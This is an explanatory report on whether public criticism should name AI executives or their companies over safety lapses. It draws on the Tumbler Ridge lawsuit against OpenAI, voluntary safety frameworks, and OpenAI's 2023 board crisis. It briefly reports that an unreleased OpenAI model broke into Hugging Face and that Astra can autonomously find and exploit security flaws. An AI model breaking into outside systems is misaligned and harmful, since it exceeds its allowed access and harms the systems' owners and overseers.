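# Naming Executives or Naming Companies: Public Campaigns over AI Safety Lapses

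## What it means to blame a person or a company for an AI safety lapse

When an AI company breaks a safety promise or sells a product that does harm, critics can blame the company or a named person, usually the chief executive. Critics have named Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of xAI. It is hard to establish whether naming them changes what their companies do.

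The same lapse can be blamed on a company or on its executives. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account over talk of gun violence and closed it, but did not call the police. In September the province sued. In Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a Canadian Press report, the attorney general, Niki Sharma, says that the company failed to warn the police. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why are OpenAI and Sam Altman being sued over a school shooting?*, which relays the Guardian, reports that the same lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended telling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

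The allegation about Altman rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the press. OpenAI has said the flagged conversations did not meet its internal criteria for reporting to the police. After the province filed its suit, a spokesperson called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and promised to keep working with law enforcement. The statement, as quoted, does not identify who decided not to report the conversations.

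A third version falls between these two. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* has "OpenAI leadership" declining to make the referral, which refers to people without naming any. This report defines personalised blame as public criticism that holds a named individual responsible for a lapse. Company-level criticism holds the organisation responsible and names no individual as at fault. "Leadership declined" therefore counts as company-level, even though most readers could guess who leads OpenAI. A safety lapse is a broken safety commitment, a missing safety disclosure, or a harm that the developer could have prevented. Whether the developer could have prevented a harm is often disputed.

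### Safety promises and the people who can break them

Many complaints about broken commitments concern a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work that could help someone make a weapon, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it gives novices real help towards making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI undertakes not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold poses a new kind of danger, and safeguards must be in place while it is still being developed. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold. According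 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The killings at Tumbler Ridge fall far below that threshold. The rule at issue there, on when to call the police, belongs to a separate set of company policies, so a critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise needs to identify one outside the framework.

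Most of these promises are voluntary. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to test their models for severe risks and act on the results, and three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already published detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By March 2025, METR (2025) had listed twelve published frameworks. Late that year, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework listed in METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

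Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and Anthropic says the goals in its safety roadmap are public targets on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". Statutes have begun to address some of the same issues, and Anthropic covers its duties under one of them, California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. Where no statute applies, the company enforces its own promises, and outsiders can use publicity and ordinary negligence law.

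A developer can also rewrite a promise before breaking it. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. The February 2026 version moved the more ambitious measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Rewriting a promise this way breaks no rule, but a critic who relied on the old wording may see little difference between rewriting it and breaking it.

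OpenAI's framework of April 2025 gives the final decisions, including whether to release a model and how much leftover risk to accept, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group inside the company reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. When the board formed that committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its leaders, as CIO Dive reported. OpenAI later made the committee independent, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and listed no company executive among its members. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described the same two bodies, but said only that the advisory group "may" review safety determinations.

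Other companies divide the power differently. When Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to existing risks, it needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Trust has a say in who sits on the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who overrule him. Some frameworks don't give outsiders a name. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 scoring exercise, gave one developer 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers but 0% for defining who owns each risk. Anyone looking for a person to blame at such a company will probably default to the chief executive.

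A chief executive's authority to make a decision does not prove that he made it. A critic who accuses him of a particular lapse needs either evidence that he took part in it or an argument that he is responsible for what his subordinates did. Philosophers of collective responsibility disagree about when such arguments work.

### Four ways of naming, and two kinds of recipient

Names turn up in campaigns for several reasons, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

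- **As the one at fault.** The province's allegation that Altman overruled his safety staff is of this kind.
- **As the addressee of a demand.** A petition may open with a chief executive's name because he can grant what it asks, and accuse him of nothing.
- **As the signatory of a document.** In December 2026 Altman and Brockman put forward OpenAI's proposal for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. Their names show who stands behind the text.
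- **As a defendant.** British Columbia's suit lists Altman individually, beside OpenAI and related entities. Plaintiffs may add an individual for tactical reasons, so one has to read the complaint to learn what they think he did.

One person can have several roles at once. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Altman is the alleged culprit and a defendant, and he also signed a public letter saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not contacted the police. His signature gave critics a personal apology to respond to. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, acknowledged the apology but called it "grossly insufficient", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims*.

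A campaign's target is whoever it blames, and its addressee is whoever it asks to act. The two are often different. Sharma's targets are OpenAI and Altman, but she has also written to federal officials asking them to change Canada's Criminal Code so that prosecutors can charge AI companies. In *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises* (2025), a press release for a compilation of complaints about OpenAI, The Tech Oversight Project blamed both the company and Altman and called on lawmakers and regulators to be warier. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the compilation (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). If a legislature acts but the target does nothing, the campaign has succeeded with its addressee, and someone who watched only the target would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

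### How much a company changed

Companies' responses to criticism range from silence to replacing the chief executive, and both campaigners and companies have reasons to present a small response as a large one. A five-step scale helps distinguish them. Suppose a developer promises to publish test results with every model, then releases one without them. All the examples below are invented.

| Level | Response | Example |
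|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company does not reply and releases its next model the same way. |
| 1 | Words or an apology | The chief executive posts that the company fell short. |
| 2 | A changed written rule or commitment | The company amends its framework to require results on the day of release. |
| 3 | A change in practice that outsiders can confirm | The next three models come with results, and an outside laboratory that tested the models vouches for them. |
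| 4 | A change in who holds power | The board moves release decisions from the chief executive to a committee that he cannot dismiss. |

Real cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It offers "initial guidelines" and says that the company is still working on a framework to codify them. This is more than words but somewhat less than a rule, so level 1 seems the safer reading until the framework appears.

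Level 3 requires outside confirmation because insiders' accounts can conflict with reporting on basic facts. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders cannot settle whether a team exists, they should not put much weight on a company's claim that the team now works differently.

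The scale measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. Anthropic's rewriting of its policy is a level 2 change, but critics who wanted firmer commitments would count it as a loss. A board may reach level 4 by removing an executive, yet keep the rules and habits that produced the lapse. Removing the executive is scapegoating if it lets the organisation escape blame.

### Why cause is hard to establish

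When a company changes its conduct after critics name its chief executive, the naming may be the cause, but the worst lapses attract many kinds of pressure at once. By late September 2026, OpenAI faced the province's suit over Tumbler Ridge and, by Tom's Hardware's count, 37 others in the United States. The premier had condemned Altman's apology, and the company had written to Evan Solomon, a federal politician, to explain why the account had not met its threshold for a report. Only some of this pressure named Altman, but all of it could have contributed to any change at OpenAI.

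Comparing cases in which critics named a person with cases in which they did not doesn't reliably show how well naming works, because critics do not pick names at random. If they save personal attacks for the gravest lapses, naming will look more effective than it is, since those lapses would have forced changes anyway. But critics may also target a person only after the company has ignored them for years. The named cases would then involve unusually stubborn companies, making naming look less effective than it is. It is unclear which distortion is larger.

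Companies could help by giving their reasons, but they rarely credit their critics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to two events. Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. The break-in may well be reason enough for these changes. Still, a company that admitted to yielding under criticism would invite more of it, so silence about critics is weak evidence that they had no effect. InfoCom, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it delayed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks independently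 of any safety incidents, but outsiders can do little more than note such a statement.

Four questions narrow things down:

1. Whom did critics name, and in which role?
2. What did they ask for, and from whom?
3. What changed, and in what order?
4. What else could explain the change?

The order of events is the most useful check on what caused a change, mainly because it can rule causes out. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* reported that when the families sued at the end of April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already improved how it assesses and escalates threats of violence. If that is right, those suits did not cause the improvement, although the shooting itself or the attention of Canadian officials might have. According to British Columbia's complaint, OpenAI also added a "red line" against violence to its guidelines for model behaviour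 in December 2025. That was two months before the shooting, so public criticism of OpenAI's part in it cannot have been the reason.

The most persuasive evidence that naming a person works would be a case in which criticism of the company had no effect for months, someone then named a person and asked for one specific thing, and the company did it without a lawsuit, regulator or new incident intervening. Such clear cases are probably rare in AI. Some help comes from other industries, where new rules sometimes put individuals' names on the record from a known date, and from experiments in which researchers decide who gets the blame.

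## The arguments for and against naming a person

In its quoted statements about Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has not said who decided against calling the police. People who favour naming executives object to this kind of omission. Their opponents reply that sometimes no single person made the decision, or that naming someone would not change the company's conduct. Both sides are making claims about how companies behave, so evidence can count against either.

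### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, but the problem readily applies to firms and markets too. *Democratic Responsibility* takes the 2008 financial crisis as an example. The Economist attributed the crisis to a series of poor decisions by numerous people, including hundreds of thousands of homeowners who had borrowed too much. The book argues that this explanation was surely correct but offers little moral clarity, because spreading responsibility across everybody can make it seem that nobody is accountable.

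Many people are also involved in releasing an AI model. Suppose one team tests a model, an advisory group reads the results, an executive approves the release, and the model then does harm that the tests missed. The testers ran the tests they had time for, the advisers relied on the testers, and the executive relied on the advisers. If critics blame only the company, none of these people has to answer for the harm. Supporters of naming therefore expect criticism of the company to get no further than level 1, words or an apology.

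Thompson's solution was to judge each person by two tests. The first is whether something the person did, or failed to do, contributed to the outcome. The second is whether the person acted knowingly and freely. Officials who make excuses dispute one or the other ("it would have happened anyway", "nobody told me"). British Columbia alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted to call the police. If this is true, he meets both tests for the decision not to call, though whether a call would have prevented the killings is a separate question. OpenAI defends the decision without saying who made it.

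Thompson gives less support to critics who name the chief executive by default. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group. In *Political ethics and public office*, he again faulted accounts that hold only isolated leaders or impersonal organisations responsible. In later essays, he urged readers to think less about the vices of individuals and more about those of institutions. His argument supports naming the person who did a particular thing, who may be a middle manager unknown outside the company. If he is right, a company should find it harder to dismiss a charge backed by evidence of a specific act than one based on a job title.

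### What insiders know and what directors fear

Insiders can usually tell who in a company did a particular thing, though outsiders often cannot. Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite, two Australian scholars of corporate crime, built *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993) around this difference. They argued that companies tend to keep clear lines of responsibility for their own use but obscure them from outsiders. Under their proposal, a court or regulator would require the company to investigate itself, report who was responsible and discipline them, and would punish the company more heavily if it produced a whitewash. They wanted to use pressure on the firm to hold individuals accountable, rather than choose between blaming one or the other.

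Ten years earlier, in *The Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, they had studied 17 large companies that had been through public scandals. The financial damage was mostly modest, but executives minded the loss of prestige, both the company's and their own, and many of the companies made reforms. In these case studies, publicity came with other kinds of pressure, so they are better evidence that executives care about prestige than that publicity caused the reforms.

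David Skeel, an American law professor, made the case for shaming directors in *Shaming in Corporate Law* (2001). When a court fines a company, the shareholders pay, and most of them had nothing to do with the offence. When a court orders a director to pay, an insurer or the company often covers the bill. But nobody can insure a director's reputation among other directors, who are a small group in which word spreads quickly. Shareholder activists have tried shaming American boards. If Skeel's reasoning holds, naming should work best on people who depend on their peers' good opinion. The founder of a private AI company does not need invitations to other boards, but he does need to recruit researchers, who may care what he has done.

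### Founders with unusual power

The problem of many hands is smaller when one person can decide alone. Zuckerberg largely can at Meta, and OpenAI's chief executive can decide on releases unless the board reverses him. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes a run of departures and reorganisations at OpenAI that seemed to consolidate power under Brockman, the company's president.

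Altman has claimed that he can act against commercial pressure. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he told Fortune he would be happy to stand before the company and its investors and tell them he was making a decision "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. If he can do that, a campaign that names him is addressing someone who can grant its demands.

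The case for naming an executive is simpler still when the executive has made a personal promise. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller version. A critic can name Altman over this without relying on a leaked document or a theory of collective responsibility, because Altman made the promise in public.

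If this argument is right, naming an executive should work best at developers where one person can order the change, and for demands that this person can grant alone. If naming works equally well at developers that decide by committee, concentrated power does not explain why it works.

### Shaming that leaves a way back

How critics name someone may matter as much as whether they do. In 1989 Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of shaming, which van Erp describes in *Shaming and Compliance*. Reintegrative shaming condemns the offence but treats the offender as a good person who did a bad thing and can put it right. Stigmatising shaming also humiliates the offender and aims to shut him out. The offence comes to define him, and he has little reason to reform because doing so would not restore his standing.

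Critics of the developer that released a model without its promised test results could write to its chief executive, "You broke this promise. Publish the results by Friday and we will say that you did." They could instead call him a liar whom nobody should trust again. That charge gives him nothing to gain by publishing the results, though it might be true and might be a good reason for a board to dismiss him.

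An executive can answer a complaint about a missing document by producing it, but a complaint about his character is hard to settle except by removing him. OpenAI's board ran into this difficulty in November 2023. After it dismissed Altman, the directors pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), in the New Yorker, cites people on the call who said he answered, "I can't change my personality." *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the passage and says Altman does not recall the remark but does not deny it.

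Van Erp breaks shaming into steps, any of which can fail. Someone has to detect an offence, link it to a person or company, and make it public. An audience has to notice and condemn it, and the offender has to care what that audience thinks. Shaming works best where members of a community agree that the act was harmful, but AI developers largely lack that agreement. An executive who releases a model early may lose standing with safety researchers and gain it with investors.

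A tax policy in Slovenia suggests that timing also matters. In 2012 the government decided to publish the names of businesses and self-employed people who owed more than €5,000. As van Erp reports, Dwenger and Treber found that taxpayers cut their debts by 8.5% before the first list appeared, with the largest improvement in industries that sell to consumers. Yet 96% of the businesses on the first list were also on the second. Van Erp concludes that shaming works only as a threat. This conclusion calls for some caution, since those still on the list after a warning were probably the least able or willing to pay. For AI campaigns, the finding suggests that a private warning with a deadline may achieve more than a surprise exposé. If so, the public won't see some of the successes, because the critics never had to publish.

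### When the company itself did it

Some philosophers deny that blame for a company's acts must ultimately fall on a person. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can be a moral agent in its own right because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for what counts as a company decision. This structure outlasts individual employees and turns what they do into company acts and policies, which may match nobody's private wishes.

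Christian List and Philip Pettit made this idea more precise in *Group Agency* (2011), using puzzles about voting. Suppose a hypothetical board will release a model only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards are too, and it decides each question by majority vote.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | So release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
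| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the tests were adequate, and two think the safeguards are adequate. The board's own rule therefore leads it to release the model, even though two of the three think it should not. If the model then does harm, a critic will struggle to name a culprit, because B and C opposed the release and A answered both questions honestly.

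Pettit concluded that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this the "problem of no hands" and reply that such conclusions are drawn too quickly and mainly because of a faulty method. One might add that all three directors in the example accepted the voting rule and could see what decision it was leading to. That would justify blaming each of them a little for a bad procedure, but it would not justify blaming the chief executive for a bad decision.

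The argument from corporate agency is much weaker when one person formally has the final say, because the company's decision is then nearly the same as that person's. It is stronger for lapses that no one chose, such as a missed test that neither of two teams took responsibility for. If procedures cause most lapses, similar lapses should recur after the named person leaves, and rewriting the procedure should do more good than a resignation.

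### Scapegoats and successors

Firms can prepare for blame. In his 1984 study of the pharmaceutical industry, Braithwaite reported that executives at some American companies told him of a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". The company drew its lines of responsibility so that this person would take the blame, and after some years of good service it moved him to a safer post. Critics who demand a culprit from such a company will get one, but the company need not change how it makes its products. A chief executive whom critics have named can similarly shift the blame by dismissing a subordinate.

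Even an honest replacement may behave much like his predecessor under the same pressures. Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, has made this point repeatedly. Asked in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) how seriously OpenAI had taken safety, she answered that it "isn't just an OpenAI question" and listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta as companies in the same race. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that after ChatGPT appeared, firms such as Google skipped internal safety procedures to release a similar product quickly.

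A company's dependence on a funder can also outlast its chief executive. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI but had delivered only part of it, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing power. Fortune (2023) quoted the judgement that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft, regardless of the nonprofit board's formal powers. A successor to Altman would have depended on the same funder, but Altman returned within days and Toner left the board.

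But competition does not determine everything a company does. Competing companies have made different promises and divided power differently, as Anthropic has with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If competition determined most of what they do, a new chief executive would release models about as fast as the old one, and rivals would have similar lapses whoever ran them.

### Toner on trusting one person

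In November 2026, Toner took the argument further on Decoder, The Verge's podcast. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that when the host asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said her position was clear, and that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, things are already in a bad way. She wants different structures, and more people with more perspectives taking part in the decisions.

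She also said that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and her reasons concerned Altman personally. She told a podcast in 2024 that the four directors had concluded they could not believe what Altman was telling them (Fortune, 2024). She alleged that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Two of its later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, disputed her criticisms. She had complained that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports their reply that the underlying model had been out for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the product's success.

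Toner's two positions are compatible, because one is about who did wrong in 2023 and the other is about how to prevent the next wrong. Her remedies do not depend on anyone's character. She told SRF that companies should disclose what they do, how they decide and what risks they see, and should let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. BGR reported that she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, have also called for legislation. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the campaign If Anyone Builds It, goes further. It calls for a globally coordinated halt to the race to superintelligence and argues that AI companies should have no vote on it.

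Her objection is strong against critics who only want Altman to behave better, or want someone nicer in his job, but much weaker against critics who use his conduct to persuade a legislature that companies need outside checks. Those critics can succeed even if he never changes.

Taebi and Safari (2023), in *On the Effectiveness and Legitimacy of ‘Shaming’ as a Strategy*, looked at companies' voluntary promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. These resemble voluntary safety frameworks in that companies mostly report on themselves. They argue that such promises will work only if companies gain public credit for keeping them, face exposure for breaking them, and have their results independently verified. Without verification, critics who name an executive may win a new promise, a level 2 change, but have no way to find out whether he kept it.

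### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how naming an executive could change his mind, and how easily his company could undo the effect. The executive bears 1% of whatever his company gains or loses. Critics attack the company over a safety lapse. Ignoring them will cost the company $100m in lost business, and fixing the lapse will cost it $300m. The executive's share is $1m if he ignores the critics and $3m if he fixes the lapse, so he ignores them.

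Now suppose the critics name him, and he would pay $2.5m to avoid the embarrassment. Ignoring the criticism then costs him $3.5m in total, while fixing the lapse still costs $3m, so he fixes it.

But he could instead spend $1m of the company's money on a publicity campaign that removes 80% of his embarrassment, perhaps by casting doubt on the critics. His share of the cost would be only $10,000.

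| What he does | His share of company costs | Personal cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores criticism of the company | $1m | none | $1m |
| Fixes the lapse | $3m | none | $3m |
| Ignores criticism that names him | $1m | $2.5m | $3.5m |
| Deflects criticism that names him | $1.01m | $0.5m | $1.51m |

He deflects because deflection costs him about half as much as the fix. Companies do behave this way. Van Erp's *Dynamics and Ambiguities of Corporate Naming and Shaming in the Global Economy* discusses the legal and media strategies they use to protect their reputations.

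Harsher criticism is a poor answer to the publicity campaign. Without the campaign, naming the executive works once the personal cost to him exceeds $2m, the difference between his share of the fix and his share of the lost business. With it, the personal cost would have to reach almost $10m. Critics would do better to cite a dated promise in the executive's own words, or a document with his signature, because these are harder to deflect than a general complaint about his values. Even then, at a personal cost of $2.5m, publicity that removed little more than a fifth of it would make deflection cheaper than fixing the problem.

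The size of an executive's stake also matters. If a founder bears 10% of gains and losses instead of 1%, fixing the lapse costs him $20m more than ignoring it, and $2.5m of embarrassment will not persuade him to fix it. So a founder may have more power than a hired manager to fix a lapse but also lose more money by doing so.

The model assumes that audiences blame a named person in a way that hurts, which experiments would need to test. It also ignores conscience. Executives who think the critics are right may fix the lapse before anyone names them, and those who think the critics are unfair may refuse even if it does them great harm. Staff may rally round a boss under attack, which reduces the harm to the boss, or they may start to leave, which increases the harm to the company. If an executive holds no equity and bears none of the company's losses, the fix costs him nothing, and the slightest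 embarrassment should be enough to make him act. If he still refuses, he has reasons the model doesn't include, perhaps fear of losing his job or a wish to build the technology first.

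## Compilations and press investigations of OpenAI's leadership

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as his harshest critics want, but he was back within a week. Campaigners and journalists have continued to name him, most fully in *The OpenAI Files*, a compilation from June 2025, and in the New Yorker's investigation of April 2026. In April 2025, another group of critics wrote to state officials about the company's legal structure and made no demand about Altman. OpenAI gave up part of its plans less than two weeks later. The two kinds of campaign overlapped too much for a clean test of their effects, but neither publication can have caused this concession, because both came after it.

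### The dismissal of November 2023

The board's public reason for removing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2024) names Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, as the leader of the effort to remove him. More details came out later. Altman had told the directors that a safety committee had approved several additions to GPT-4, but according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner learned that it had approved only one. He also had not told them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

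Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told directors she had doubts about Sam Altman's leadership, and she, Toner and Sutskever began documenting what he did. On 16 November the board voted to dismiss him and make Murati interim chief executive.

These charges concern specific acts, which Thompson thought should be the basis for blame. But the directors were reluctant to explain them. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors either explained Altman's dismissal within 30 minutes or resigned. Nearly all the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, then threatened to leave too. Farrow and Marantz describe a counter-campaign by Altman and investors such as Microsoft that left the directors with no good options.

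The directors probably failed more because the company was likely to collapse than because they kept their evidence private. Publishing it might have made the staff less loyal to Altman, but Murati and Sutskever had helped to collect the evidence and knew much of it, and they still joined the revolt. By the end of that week the choice was between OpenAI with Altman and perhaps no OpenAI at all, and publishing a dossier would not have changed that.

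Altman's dismissal was a level 4 change, a change in who holds power, but it lasted about five days. The lasting change was to the board, where three of the four directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats and only Adam D'Angelo kept his.

The new board commissioned an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the lawyers had found a breakdown of trust but no conduct that required Altman's removal, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. But Nolan reports that people attributed the dismissal to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety". Outsiders cannot easily settle the point because, as Farrow and Marantz found, the inquiry produced no written report. Six insiders told them that this was deliberate.

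After the dismissal, investors reportedly began to press OpenAI to end its nonprofit control. According to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, the $6.6 billion that investors put in during a late 2024 funding round would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit business with no caps on profits. If those reports are right, the attempt to remove OpenAI's leader helped turn investors against the nonprofit board, the only body with the power to do so.

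### A letter about the company's structure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to satisfy them by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This corporation would run the business. The nonprofit, which until then had controlled everything, would hold shares and do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

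To do this, OpenAI needed the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the state law officers who supervise charities. It also had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

On 23 April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general. The signatories asked them to demand an explanation of how the plan served OpenAI's charitable purpose, and to stop it and keep the nonprofit in control.

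The signatories made a legal argument. The nonprofit's directors owe a duty to the public, which the attorneys general can enforce in court. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could sue them for striking the wrong balance. The states would therefore lose their power over the business if control moved from the nonprofit's board to the corporation's. The signatories listed six safeguards at risk. They expected the plan to end the mission's priority over profit and the enforceable duty to the public. They thought it would probably also end the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They could not tell whether the other two safeguards would survive.

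Altman appears throughout the letter, mostly as a witness. In 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and he listed the safeguards. The signatories pointedly asked why the same safeguards had become obstacles a year later. Their argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the legal duty would be the same even if Altman had changed his mind in good faith. The letter therefore counts as company-level criticism, although it quotes him more than anyone else.

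OpenAI told Goldman that the nonprofit would be strengthened and that the new corporation would resemble Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed worked there. Casting doubt on critics' motives can sway the public, but it is less effective with an official who has to rule on the plan regardless of who wrote to him.

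On 5 May, twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to California's attorney general later that month, OpenAI (2025) said that its board had decided this after deliberating, consulting civic leaders and engaging with the two attorneys general. It also accused Musk, who was suing to block the restructuring, of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

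Companies rarely give outsiders credit, but OpenAI gave some to officials and civic leaders while complaining about the critic who had taken Altman to court. This is limited evidence of their influence, though, because OpenAI was writing to a man whose approval it needed and had good reason to tell him he had been persuasive.

The reversal also cannot be attributed to the letter alone. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups had been lobbying against the plan, twelve former employees had asked to be heard in Musk's case, and the talks with the attorneys general may have been going badly for reasons nobody has published. These pressures were all directed at authorities with the power to refuse OpenAI, which could ignore Hinton but could not restructure without the two approvals.

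The size of the concession is also disputed. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recalls that many people hailed it as a win for public pressure, but that it began to look hollower once they studied the details. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that it left Altman only partway to his goal of separating the business from the nonprofit.

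### What is in The OpenAI Files

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025, six weeks after the reversal, so the report cannot have caused the reversal. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report, according to Field in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The report is an interactive website of more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. The Tech Oversight Project says it draws on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

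Almost none of the compiled material was new. The compilers gathered it from corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports, and added charts. The two hundred sources are not all independent. Murati's remark that she was not comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI" and Sutskever's that Altman should not have his finger on the button both reached the public through one journalist, Karen Hao. Some of the people cited also have interests of their own, such as Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic.

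The groups bill *The OpenAI Files* (2025) as a record of concerns about governance practices, leadership integrity and organisational culture. The site itself has four main parts:

- The part on restructuring argues that OpenAI was lifting its limits on investors' profits to please investors, and that the nonprofit might keep control in name without the authority to use it.
- The part on transparency and safety covers hurried safety tests and the exit agreements that kept former staff quiet.
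- The part on conflicts of interest lists directors with stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI.
- The part headed "CEO Integrity" is about Altman.

In *The OpenAI Files*, Filonov summarises the case against Sam Altman. People had tried to remove him at each of the three organisations he had led. Senior staff at his first company, Loopt, twice asked its board to remove him, citing deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The compilation says that the start-up investor Y Combinator forced him out over absence and self-enrichment. It also alleges that he falsely told OpenAI directors that lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process and that one director wanted another removed. It says he played down his financial interest in OpenAI, although much of his fortune is in companies that work with it.

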